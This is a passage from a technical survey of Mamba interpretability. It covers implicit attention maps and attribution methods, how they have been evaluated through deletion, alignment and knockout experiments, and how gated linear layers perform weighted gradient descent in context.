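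Two other methods take the model's prediction into account. Mamba-Attribution, also from Ali and colleagues, computes the gradient of a chosen class score with respect to each block's gated SSM output. It multiplies the channel-averaged gradient by the channel-averaged map, sets negative products to zero, and combines the layers as rollout does. LaTIM's third score, ALTI-Logit, takes the dot product of $T_i(x_j)$ with the output vector of a chosen next token. The sign shows whether the contribution raises or lowers that token's score. ALTI-Logit traces contributions in later layers back to the input tokens by multiplying matrices of relative contributions whose rows sum to one.

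| Method | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Channel average | Net weight for each pair of tokens in a layer | Opposite weights in different channels, values, output projection |
| Rollout | Indirect routes through other tokens | Which channels carried the information, plus everything the average discards |
| Mamba-Attribution | Relevance to one chosen class, indirect routes | Negative products, separate channels |
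| LaTIM, vector length | Size of the full contribution to the block's output | Direction, indirect routes |
| LaTIM, ALTI | Share of the block's output that a token accounts for | Direction, contributions that others cancel, indirect routes |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | Sign and size of the effect on one chosen next token | Effects on all other next tokens |

### Influence through the coefficients

All the methods in the table compute their token-to-token weights with $B$, $C$ and the step sizes held constant, so they can miss a token's influence on the output through those parameters. A recall task from *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) gives an example. The paper studies a simplified one-layer Mamba without gate, activation or decay. The model receives facts such as "A 6 B 3", then "A" again, and has to output "6".

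In the proposed solution, half of the channels use the convolution to carry the previous token, and the other half carry the current one. If "6" follows "A", the layer computes the key from "A" at the position of "6" and stores it together with both tokens. When "A" appears again, the query matches this key. The output projection keeps only the channels with the current token, so the answer is "6". The weights of trained models had almost exactly this structure, up to changes of basis. A block with only an SSM and a convolution of width 2 reached nearly perfect recall but failed completely without the convolution.

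For this circuit, the SSM's map puts the last query's weight on the position of "6". The whole-block map puts it on the first "A" in half of the channels and on "6" in the other half, but the output projection then removes the channels with weight on "A". LaTIM includes the projection, so it attributes the entire contribution to "6".

The first "A" is essential, because no key would match the query if another letter replaced it. But "A" affects the answer only through the key, which LaTIM treats as given, so LaTIM assigns "A" a contribution of zero.

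*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) attributes the difference in a class's score between an image and a reference input partly to the coefficients. The reference is random noise, and the method averages over four samples. An earlier method, MambaLRP, treats the step size, $B$ and $C$ as constants, as the maps do. MambaLIFT instead divides each change in a product among its factors. Suppose the step size rises from 1 in the reference to 2 in the image, the input rises from 1 to 3, and $B$ stays at 1. The product then rises from 1 to 6. Of this increase of 5, 1 comes from the step size alone, 2 from the input alone, and 2 from both changing together. The method splits the joint part equally, so the step size gets 2 and the input gets 3. When all three factors change, each also gets a third of the part that depends on all of them.

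These rules were developed for VMamba, an image model that scans each picture in four directions. The shares add up to the difference in the class score, to within rounding error. But the effects did not add up in the same way when Kakati and Puhan intervened on the mechanisms directly, and they caution that the shares do not estimate an intervention's effects.

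## What the extracted maps show and how they have been tested

The first evidence for the maps was visual. Researchers later deleted the parts of an input with the largest weights, compared maps with known word alignments, and removed matrix entries while a model ran. Maps of the whole Mamba block do better on the deletion and segmentation tests than maps of the SSM alone. There is less evidence that a large weight marks an influential token.

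### Side by side with a transformer

Ali and colleagues plotted maps from Mamba-130M beside those from the transformer Pythia-160M for passages from LAMBADA. The plots cover the first 64 tokens at 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth. The two models' maps look alike, and in both models the weights between distant tokens appear mainly in the deeper layers. Wolf and colleagues saw the same trend with depth in whole-block maps of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, an RWKV model and a version of Griffin, all on a 32-token prompt.

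These are impressions from a few plots, without a measure of similarity. Ali and colleagues also plot rescaled absolute values only for Mamba, so in those plots negative and positive weights look the same, and a map with tiny weights looks as active as one with large weights. They say some columns that show diffuse attention in the Mamba plots have little activity in practice.

Ali and colleagues made a similar comparison for images. Vision models read a picture as a sequence of patches, row by row, so the patch directly above another comes one row length earlier in the sequence. Maps from Vision Mamba and from the transformer DeiT both have bands at that distance. On average over the test set, the patches closest to Vision Mamba's classification token influenced it most, as one would expect from a layer whose weights decay with distance. Ali and colleagues suggest that a classification token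 without a fixed place in the image might work better.

### Deleting pixels and outlining objects

Ali and colleagues also ran two numerical tests on ImageNet pictures. In the deletion test, they ranked an image's pixels by relevance, blacked them out step by step and recorded the classifier's accuracy. With a good ranking, accuracy falls quickly if the most relevant pixels are deleted first and slowly if the least relevant are deleted first. The score is the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels deleted. In the segmentation test, they turned the heatmap into an outline of the object and compared it with a reference outline. The overlap score is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them.

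Wolf and colleagues repeated both tests with maps that include the convolution and the gate. All scores are percentages, and "raw" means a plain average of the maps over layers.

| Test | Method | Transformer | Mamba, SSM only | Mamba, whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | Raw | 20.7 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| | Rollout | 20.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| | Attribution | 15.4 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
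| Least relevant first (higher is better) | Raw | 40.8 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| | Rollout | 43.5 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| | Attribution | 48.1 | 39.6 | 51.3 |
| Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Raw | 36.9 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| | Rollout | 47.9 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
| | Attribution | 60.6 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

The two Mamba columns are directly comparable, and the whole-block map scores better in every row. Comparisons with the transformer are less reliable because the deletion score depends on both the classifier and the ranking. In five of the six deletion rows, the SSM-only score is lower than the transformer score, regardless of whether a low score is good or bad in that row. Ali and colleagues suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to black patches, and propose blurring patches instead of blacking them out.

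The gap between the two deletion orders should depend less on such sensitivity. For attribution, the gap is 32.7 points for the transformer, 23.0 for the SSM-only map and 40.0 for the whole-block map. Kakati and Puhan score MambaLIFT by a gap of this kind on 1,000 held-out images. They run the test with two replacements, the mean colour and a blurred image, because the choice affects the results.

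Wolf and colleagues also dropped one component at a time from the attribution map and measured the segmentation overlap. The full map scored 62.5, and removing the activation lowered this only to 62.4. Without the gate the score fell to 55.8, and without the convolution to 50.6. The SSM alone scored 53.2, so adding the other components without the convolution made the map worse. Wolf and colleagues note that the convolution smooths the map. Part of its benefit here may come from that smoothing, since objects cover connected regions.

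Segmentation is an indirect test of an explanation. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, a faithful heatmap should include the water, but this would lower its segmentation score.

The evidence on text is thinner. Ali and colleagues compared a Mamba-130M model with BERT, a transformer, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In the first test, they restored the words of a blanked-out review, most relevant first. In the second, they removed words, least relevant first. Mamba-Attribution did about as well as the equivalent method for BERT, though they caution that the two models' scores are not directly comparable. Wolf and colleagues ran the same two tests on Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, using questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. They report that the whole-block map improved the score by at least 2.2% on the first test and over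 10% on the second. But the caption and column heading of their results table contradict each other on whether a higher score is better in the first test.

The attributions were also put to practical use in a method that writes prompts with worked examples. On Snarks, a sarcasm-recognition test, a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba improved from 44.5% to 53.1% with SSM-only attributions and to 56.2% with whole-block ones. On the two other benchmarks, scores with the two kinds of attribution differed by at most 1.2 points.

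### Comparing maps with a known answer

In a copying task, the source of each copied token is known in advance. Pitorro and Treviso trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. The reference map has ones on the diagonal that links each copied token to its original, and on the two neighbouring diagonals to allow for small shifts. They took the extracted maps from the layer where copying seemed to happen, which was layer 4 in Mamba-1 and layer 3 in Mamba-2. The table gives average precision, which is 1 when all the reference positions in a map score higher than the other positions.

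| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention (Ali and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 |

LaTIM, which combines channels as vectors instead of averaging their weights, does much better than the other methods on Mamba-2. On Mamba-1 it is only slightly better, and no method comes close to the reference. The gap may be due to a weakness of the maps, or Mamba-1 may spread the copying over several layers.

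For translation, Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned models with 130 and 370 million parameters and compared the maps with word alignments. On a German–English set with gold-standard alignments, hidden attention had an alignment error rate of 0.84 to 0.85, where 0 is perfect, and LaTIM's vector length had 0.44 to 0.52. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an alternative to such maps that passes the output score backwards through the network, using a rule for each operation. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) lists Mamba's SiLU activation, selective SSM and gate as obstacles to this method. MambaLRP, which adapts it to Mamba-1, scored 0.47 to 0.50, better than LaTIM's ALTI-Logit at 0.68 to 0.69. MambaLRP and ALTI-Logit combine all the layers, whereas the scores for hidden attention and vector length come from the best single layer, which gives those two an advantage.

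An alignment describes how people match the words of two sentences. A low error shows that a map agrees with those matches, but a model could translate well without moving information between the same words. An automatic aligner produced the reference for the larger French–English and German–English test sets, so the error there measures agreement with another model's output.

Koren and colleagues used a reference closer to the mechanism itself, the ideal map that theory gives for their recall task. They found that trained models of several widths and state sizes approximated this map well. The state showed a clear pattern only after they projected it onto the vocabulary.

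Pitorro and Treviso also used the maps to study failures. They gave a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 a long text with several key-number pairs and asked for one of the numbers. In an example where the model returned the wrong number, LaTIM's map did not consistently highlight the right key. They report that the hidden-attention map did not show this problem and often highlighted misleading tokens. In another task, counting frequent words, the weight on repeated words faded with distance, which they suggest may explain the poor counts. They acknowledge that interpretability is harder to assess on such tasks.

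### Why a weight need not measure influence

Researchers have argued about whether attention maps explain transformers since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. All three groups that built these tools for Mamba cite the paper and reply that attention weights have still been useful for explanation, which is a weaker claim than saying the weights are faithful.

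Mamba gives a further reason for doubt, because a token also changes the weights of other tokens. In the three-token example from the earlier sections, the last row of the matrix was $0.4, 1.6, 3$ and the values were 2, 1 and 3, which gave an output of 11.4. Setting the second token's weight to zero lowers the output to 9.8. Now delete the second token from the text instead, leaving the other tokens' coefficients as they are. Its decay factor of 0.5 disappears too, so the first token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the output is

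$$0.8\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 3 = 10.6.$$

The second token's contribution in the map is 1.6, but adding that token raises the output by only 0.8, because it also erases half of what the first token had stored.

A blacked-out image patch still has its own step size, key and value, so it can write to the state and erase what is there. Some of the change in accuracy may therefore come from the black patch rather than the loss of the original content.

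Later layers can also undo a contribution. If one layer adds 0.4 times a token's value to the last position and the next layer subtracts the same amount, both maps have a large entry for a token that has no effect on the prediction. The deletion tests capture this cancellation because they measure the output of the complete model. But they only test how a method ranks pixels, so any method that ranks the main object's pixels first would do well, even if its individual weights were wrong.

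### Removing connections

In knockout experiments, researchers set the entries of the hidden attention matrix between chosen tokens to zero while the model runs, then measure how the prediction changes. The method comes from work on factual recall in transformers, where a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" has a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by").

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried to block single connections in Mamba-2.8B by subtracting a token's contribution, as calculated from the map. The model could often still refer to that token in copying and recall tasks. They attribute this to the convolution, which spans four positions. Part of each token's content also enters the SSM at the next three positions, and the subtraction did not remove the entries for those positions.

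They therefore used a coarser intervention. At a chosen token, they replaced the input to the convolution with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in a window of ten layers. This blocks the token's information from reaching any later position through those layers. They applied it to 700 facts from six relations, with these results:

- Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer most in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48 of 64. They interpret the early effect as the model assembling a name from several tokens, and the later one as the model passing information about the subject to later tokens.
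- Blocking only the last token of the subject had its main early effect around layers 20 and 21. In the first few layers it did less damage, and they suggest that later layers can compensate.
- Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early and middle layers.

A separate experiment suggests that the SSM plays a similar role. It swapped the subject of each prompt, for example using Pelé in place of Michael Jordan, and then restored some of the activations from the original prompt. Restoring the SSM's outputs brought back the original answer only when done at the last token and in later layers, as with attention layers in GPT models.

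Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, went back to removing individual entries. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison predicted correctly. They zeroed only the entries from one group of tokens to the last token, in nine consecutive layers at a time. They tested Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and several transformers.

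| Connection removed | Mamba models | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to last token | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation to last token | Matters mainly in later layers | Matters most in very early layers |
| First token to last token | Little effect | Strong effect |
| Last token to itself | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba: a drop, then a sharp rise in the last layers | Little effect |

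The subject result is the best supported. It holds for every model they tested, including Llama 3 and Mistral, and the sensitive layers are about 70% of the way through the model. Layers 43 to 48 in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment are in the same range, although the two groups used different interventions and different facts.

The two studies blocked different connections from the relation tokens. Endy and colleagues cut only the direct connection to the last token and found an effect in later layers, while Sen Sharma and colleagues also blocked transfer to the tokens in between and found an effect in early and middle layers. Both results fit a model that first combines the relation tokens with one another and later passes the result to the last token.

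The convolution complicates this comparison because it leaks information from each token into later positions. In "Beats Music is owned by", with one token per word, part of "Music" enters the SSM at "is", "owned" and "by". Zeroing the subject's entries doesn't remove that part, but zeroing the relation's entries removes some of it. The measured effect of the subject may therefore be too small, and the measured effect of the relation may partly come from losing information about the subject. Endy and colleagues defend their simple version on the grounds that it reproduces patterns known from transformers, but they accept that it cannot explain the role of the convolution or the gate.

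The last row of the table shows an odd rise. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer jumped to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. By cutting one layer at a time, they traced the effect to the final layer, but they don't explain it. One possibility is that the knockout sharpens the model's output distribution. The model already gets every fact in the sample right, so this would favour the correct answer without any gain in knowledge. Endy and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that zeroed connections never occur in normal use.

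They also divided the channels by how fast their states decay. Removing the subject's connections in only the slowest third had almost the same effect as removing them in all channels, while removing them in only the fastest third had little effect. This is plausible because fast channels would have lost information about the subject by the end of the prompt. However, the classification uses only the fixed matrix $A$, and a channel classified as slow can still decay quickly if its step sizes are large.

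Knockouts show that a connection matters for a prediction, which the maps alone cannot do. They do not show what information passes through the connection, and they miss routes through other tokens. They also do not test the size of the weights, because Endy and colleagues chose which entries to remove by the token's role, not the entry's weight. This could matter for the first token. Nguyen and colleagues count the channels of Falcon-Mamba-7B whose maps have a large average weight on that token, yet removing its connection to the last token barely affects factual recall. Removing entries in order of weight, and comparing the drop in probability with the weight removed, would test the maps as explanations much more directly.

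### Differential Mamba as a test of the view

If the implicit-attention view describes something real about Mamba, it should also help people design better layers. Differential Mamba is one test of this, because the whole-block formulation led Schneider and colleagues to subtract complete Mamba blocks, not just the SSMs inside them. They suspected that Mamba gives too much weight to irrelevant tokens partly because it has no softmax to suppress small scores.

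They compared the options in six-layer models with about 128 million parameters on Text8, a dataset of Wikipedia text:

| Model | Perplexity | With added normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 2.577 | – |
| Subtraction between SSMs | 2.520 | 2.512 |
| Subtraction between whole blocks | 2.508 | 2.493 |

Whole-block subtraction performed best, as the view predicts. However, subtraction between SSMs also beat ordinary Mamba here, contrary to what Schneider and colleagues write in the text. It accounts for 0.065 of the total improvement of 0.084.

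The results on long texts are stronger. Schneider and colleagues replaced the last 12 layers of a pretrained 370-million-parameter Mamba and tested it on BABILong, which requires a model to combine facts scattered through a long passage. After fine-tuning on the tasks, the new model's score was up to 2.11 times as high as ordinary Mamba's, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. They also trained models of this size from scratch on 50 billion tokens. The best of these alternated ordinary and differential layers, and lowered perplexity from 11.21 to 11.08 on the Pile, a mixed text collection, and from 28.06 to 26.62 on books.

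It is less clear that the differential design works by reducing noise. The evidence for this comes from a probe trained to predict the next token from each layer's activations. In most layers, the probe gave the correct answer a higher probability in the differential model. This shows the answer is easier to read from the activations, but it does not measure how much weight the maps place on irrelevant tokens.

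## Gradient descent in linear attention and what the decay mask changes

A map of token-to-token weights shows which tokens contribute to an output, but not what the layer computes from them. When a prompt contains examples of a simple task, one layer of linear attention with suitable parameters performs one step of gradient descent on those examples. Through the duality, the same construction applies to Mamba-2, where the decay mask gives each example its own weight in the step.

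### In-context regression

The standard test task is in-context regression, which is small enough to analyse by hand. A prompt lists $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and then a query $x_q$. Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and $y_i = w^\top x_i$ for some vector $w$ that does not appear in the prompt. The model has to predict $w^\top x_q$. For example, with $d = 1$ and the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, $w$ is 2, so the right answer for the query 2 is 4.

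The model's parameters stay fixed after training, but every prompt uses a new random $w$, so the model has to infer $w$ from the pairs in that prompt.

### One layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent would solve this task by starting from a guess for $w$ and moving it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The error on the examples and its gradient are

$$\ell(w) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla \ell(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

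At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ leads to $w_1 = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

$$w_1^\top x_q = \eta \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i^\top x_q.$$

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that linear attention can compute exactly this. The output of linear attention at the last position is $\sum_i v_i\,k_i^\top q$. One construction makes each example a single token that contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and makes the query token $(x_q, 0)$. The key and query matrices copy the $x$ part of a token, and the value matrix copies the $y$ part and multiplies it by $\eta$. Then $k_i = x_i$, $q = x_q$ and $v_i = \eta y_i$, and the two formulas are the same. The query token has a zero in place of its label, so it adds nothing to the sum.

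The published construction differs in dividing the loss by $n$ and giving the value matrix a minus sign. With the minus sign, the layer also replaces each label $y_i$ with the residual $y_i - w_1^\top x_i$, the error left after the first step. A second layer can then use these residuals to take a second gradient descent step.

The construction depends on several assumptions:

- **$x_i$ and $y_i$ share a token.** This is the most important one, because the layer computes the key and the value from the same vector. In ordinary text a label comes after its input, so something earlier in the model, such as another attention layer or Mamba's short convolution, would first have to bring the two together.
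- There is no softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match the gradient step, though two heads can approximate it by subtracting their outputs.
- The descent starts at $w = 0$.
- The labels depend linearly on $x_i$. For other functions, a feed-forward layer placed before the attention can supply features in which the relation is closer to linear.

The formula can also be read as kernel smoothing, since it adds up the labels, each multiplied by the similarity between its input and the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer fits both descriptions, but they argue that the gradient description is better because it extends to deeper models, where each layer works on the residuals left by the previous one.

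They also tested whether training leads to this solution. They trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts of 10 examples with 10-dimensional inputs and compared it with one gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two had the same loss and almost identical predictions. Their predictions still agreed when the inputs came from a wider range than in training, although both became much less accurate. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices matched the construction, and averaging the trained and constructed parameters did not change the loss.

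Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match their performance with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that no setting of a single linear-attention layer achieves a lower expected error on this kind of task than one step of gradient descent.

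### The same parameters in Mamba-2

In attention letters, which leave $x$ free for the regression inputs, the recurrence of a Mamba-2 head is

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t,$$

with the step size folded into the keys. The gradient step carries over as follows.

1. Choose the projections as before, so that $k_i = x_i$, $v_i = y_i$ and the last query is $x_q$.
2. Set every $a_t$ to 1. The state after the examples is $S_n = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. Apart from the factor $\eta$, which the output projection can supply, this is the vector $w_1$ written as a row. The state holds the result of the gradient step, and the query reads the prediction from it.
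3. Now let the decay factors fall below 1. Every factor after step $i$ multiplies what example $i$ wrote, so at the query

$$S_{n+1} = \sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\, y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \omega_i = a_{i+1}a_{i+2}\cdots a_{n+1}.$$

The numbers $\omega_i$ are the entries $L_{n+1,i}$ in the last row of the decay mask. The prediction $\eta\sum_i \omega_i\,y_i\,x_i^\top x_q$ is again one gradient step from zero, but on a weighted loss:

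$$\ell_\omega(w) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\,(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2.$$

An example with $\omega_i = 0.5$ counts half as much as one with $\omega_i = 1$. With a pure decay mask, later examples count at least as much as earlier ones.

A real Mamba-2 layer can approach Step 2 but not reach it, because its decay factors $e^{\Delta_t A}$ are always below 1. Training can bring them as close to 1 as needed by moving $A$ towards zero.

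### Three examples and a query

No single $w$ fits the one-dimensional pairs $(1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The least-squares $w$ is the average of the labels, $5/3$, which is also the prediction for query 1. Without decay, the state is $1 + 1 + 3 = 5$, and multiplying it by a learning rate of $1/3$ gives the same prediction.

Now let every decay factor be 0.5, including the one at the query token. The state becomes 1, then $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, then $0.75 + 3 = 3.75$, and at the query $1.875 = 15/8$. The example weights are $1/8$, $1/4$ and $1/2$, which add up to $7/8$. With the learning rate set to one over this total, the prediction is

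$$\frac{8}{7}\Big(\frac18\cdot 1 + \frac14\cdot 1 + \frac12\cdot 3\Big) = \frac{15}{7} \approx 2.14.$$

The decay moves the prediction from $5/3$ towards the most recent label. This improves the prediction if the relation between $x$ and $y$ has changed since the first two examples, but makes it less accurate if the third label was just noisy.

With the old learning rate of $1/3$, the same decays would give a prediction of $0.625$, below every label in the prompt. However, decay makes the right learning rate depend less on the length of the prompt. Suppose every label is 1. With no decay and a rate of $1/3$, three examples give the correct prediction of 1, but six give 2. With decays of 0.5 and a rate of $8/7$, three examples also give 1, but six give only 1.125, because the decay weights always sum to less than 1.

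### The step size also sets the write

So far we have folded the step size into the keys. If we instead write it out, and the projection for $B$ copies $x_i$, then the weight of example $i$ is its own step size times the later decays, $\Delta_i\,a_{i+1}\cdots a_{n+1}$.

Earlier examples can now have larger weights than later ones. With $A = -1$, step sizes of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 for three examples and 0.1 for the query, the example weights are 0.74, 0.08 and 0.09. This is useful only if the layer can determine from the token itself that the first example should get a large step.

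Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, derive a similar formula for a one-layer Mamba-1 with all entries of $A$ equal to $-1$. It uses the zero-order hold. With $g_i$ for the fraction of the state that token $i$ erases, which is also its write strength, the weight of an example is

$$\omega_i = g_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{n+1}(1-g_j).$$

These weights sum to at most 1, whatever the length of the prompt. A token with $g_i$ near zero adds almost nothing to the state and erases almost nothing from it.

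### Weighted preconditioned gradient descent

The most complete treatment of gradient steps with decay is *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025). It covers gated linear attention, a family of layers that multiply the previous state, entry by entry, by a matrix of gates:

$$S_i = G_i \circ S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad o_i = S_i\,q_i.$$

The layer computes $G_i$ from token $i$. If all entries of $G_i$ are equal, the gate is a scalar and the layer has the form of a Mamba-2 head, but without the link between decay and write strength.

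The key and query matrices no longer have to copy $x$ unchanged. Let them apply matrices $P_k$ and $P_q$ to it, and let the value matrix copy $y$. For scalar gates, Theorem 1 then gives the prediction

$$\hat y = x_q^\top P \sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\,y_i\,x_i, \qquad P = P_q P_k^\top,$$

with $\omega_i$ the product of the gates after step $i$. This is one step of weighted preconditioned gradient descent. The $\omega_i$ weight the examples, and the fixed matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, multiplies the gradient.

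A preconditioner helps when some input features vary more than others. Suppose the first feature typically has size 10 and the second size 1. The squared error then curves about 100 times more steeply along the first coordinate of $w$. A learning rate small enough to avoid overshooting along that coordinate barely moves the second one in a single step. A diagonal $P$ with entries in the ratio 1 to 100 corrects this, and training can build it into the parameters because the input distribution is the same for every prompt.

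The value contains only $y_i$, so the product $v_ik_i^\top$ has nonzero entries only in its last row. Unrolling the recurrence multiplies that row by the later gates, and applying the last query gives the formula in Theorem 1.

The theorem also covers gates that differ between the coordinates of the key, as Mamba-1's decays do. Each example then has a separate weight for each coordinate of $P_k^\top x_i$. If one coefficient of $w$ changes quickly during the prompt and another is stable, the layer can use just the recent examples for the first coefficient and the whole prompt for the second.

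Li and colleagues call the weights data-dependent because the gates depend on the tokens. In their layer, a token's gate affects only the examples before it, so an example does not affect its own weight. In Mamba-2, an example does affect its own weight, through the step size.

### Several layers

Theorem 2 extends the result to several layers with skip connections, which add each layer's output to its input. If every example could attend to the whole prompt, each layer would subtract the current prediction from the labels and take one more gradient step on the same loss. But a recurrent layer is causal, so the state at example $i$ depends only on the examples up to $i$.

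As a result, each position has its own estimate of $w$. With scalar gates and $\beta_i$ for the estimate at position $i$, each layer makes the update

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + P\sum_{j\le i} L_{ij}\,(y_j - x_j^\top\beta_j)\,x_j.$$

The residual of example $j$ uses the estimate $\beta_j$, which does not depend on later examples, so the sum is not the gradient of a single loss at a single $w$.

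The query's update has another extra term. After the first layer, the query token's label slot contains the negative of the current prediction, so the query also writes to the state. This write multiplies the old estimate by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha = x_q^\top P x_q$, before the layer adds the new step.

The three pairs from before show what causality does. Use no decay and $P = 1/3$ in both layers. After the first layer, the estimates at the three examples are $1/3$, $2/3$ and $5/3$, and the estimate at the query is also $5/3$. An ordinary second gradient step would change nothing, because $5/3$ already minimises the squared error. But the causal residuals are $2/3$, $1/3$ and $4/3$, so the second layer gives

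$$\Big(1-\frac13\Big)\frac53 + \frac13\Big(\frac23+\frac13+\frac43\Big) = \frac{17}{9} \approx 1.89.$$

The second layer moved the estimate away from the optimum. A trained model would have a different $P$ in each layer, so it need not do this badly. Li and colleagues report that two- and three-layer models had lower errors than one-layer models. They also cite an earlier result that causal masking limits how far such layers converge, much as a learning rate that never shrinks limits online gradient descent.

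The theorem assumes that the gates depend only on the inputs $x_i$, so the example weights are the same in every layer. Li and colleagues mention that the result also holds without this assumption, but each layer then has its own weights. The model has no feed-forward layers.

### Prompts with more than one task

If all examples in a prompt share the same $w$ and their order carries no information, there is no reason to prefer later examples. To find out when unequal weights help, Li and colleagues let each example have its own vector $\beta_i$, correlated to some degree with the vector $\beta$ that determines the query's label. Let $r_i$ be the correlation between $\beta_i$ and $\beta$, and let the matrix $R$ contain the correlations among the examples' vectors. For independent standard normal inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best single step uses $P = I$ and the example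 weights

$$\omega^\star = \big(R + (d+\sigma^2+1)\,I\big)^{-1} r,$$

up to a common scale that $P$ can absorb. Examples with a higher correlation $r_i$ tend to have larger weights, and $R$ corrects for examples that repeat the same information. The term $d+\sigma^2+1$ reflects the error of a single step, which treats the inputs as perpendicular even though they overlap by chance.

For general input distributions, they prove that the best combination of $P$ and $\omega$ is unique up to scale if the eigenvalues meet a condition. The gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the input covariance, times the gap between the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of $R$, must be smaller than a bound that grows with the total variance of the inputs and the label noise. Standard normal inputs always meet the condition because the first gap is zero.

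These are the best weights that any single step could use. A gated layer has to produce them from the tokens, which is difficult when the tokens are random numbers. Li and colleagues therefore consider prompts with $K$ blocks of examples, one for each task, each ending in a delimiter token. Extra coordinates mark each token as an example or a particular delimiter. The gate can then stay near 1 on all examples and take a different value at each delimiter.

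Suppose two tasks are uncorrelated with each other and have equally many examples. If the first has correlation 0.2 with the query's task and the second has correlation 0.8, the best weights are in the same ratio as the correlations, 1 to 4. The layer produces this ratio with a gate of 0.25 at the first delimiter. If the first task is irrelevant, a gate near zero clears the state before the second task begins.

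Scalar gates are at most 1, so they can lower the weight of earlier tasks relative to later ones but never raise it. By Theorem 5, the lowest error the scalar-gated layer can reach equals the lowest error of a single gradient descent step whose example weights are constant within each task and never decrease from one task to the next. This is also the lowest error possible with unrestricted weights if the tasks are uncorrelated with each other, have the same number of examples, and appear in order of increasing correlation with the query's task.

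### When gating helps, and by how much

Plain linear attention corresponds to equal weights. Since a gated layer can approach equal weights too, its best error is never higher. For two uncorrelated tasks with $m$ examples each, Li and colleagues' general formula for the difference between equal and optimal weights simplifies to

$$\frac{m}{m+d+\sigma^2+1}\cdot\frac{(r_1-r_2)^2}{2},$$

measured relative to the error of always predicting zero on noiseless labels. The advantage is zero when both tasks are equally relevant, and it grows with the difference in relevance and with the number of examples.

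The experiments used two tasks, 10-dimensional inputs, no label noise and up to 50 examples per task. The values in this table come from the formulas, evaluated at 50 examples per task. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

| Correlations with the query's task (first, second) | Linear attention | Scalar gates | Best single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
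| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The trained models matched these predictions closely. In the last row the more relevant task comes first, and scalar gates have no advantage over linear attention because equal weights are the best they can do. (The paper's text has this comparison the wrong way round, with the gated layer's error below the optimum.)

In the second and fourth rows, 32% of the variance of the query's vector is unrelated to either task, so the error could not fall below 0.32 even with unlimited examples.

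Gated models without delimiters performed worst, behind even linear attention. Li and colleagues attribute this to weights that vary with the random inputs in each prompt. The gate was a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the token's entries with no constant term, so without the extra coordinates it could not stay near 1. Mamba's step size includes a learned constant, so Mamba may not have this problem.

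### Vector gates and Mamba-2's heads

Theorem 6 removes the restriction on the order of the tasks by giving each row of the state its own gate. The layer writes the label into several rows, and a final linear map combines them. Two rows are enough for the last case in the table. The first never decays, so its example weights for the two tasks are $(1, 1)$. The second clears its content at the first delimiter, so its weights are $(0, 1)$. Multiplying the first by 0.8 and the second by $-0.6$ and adding them gives

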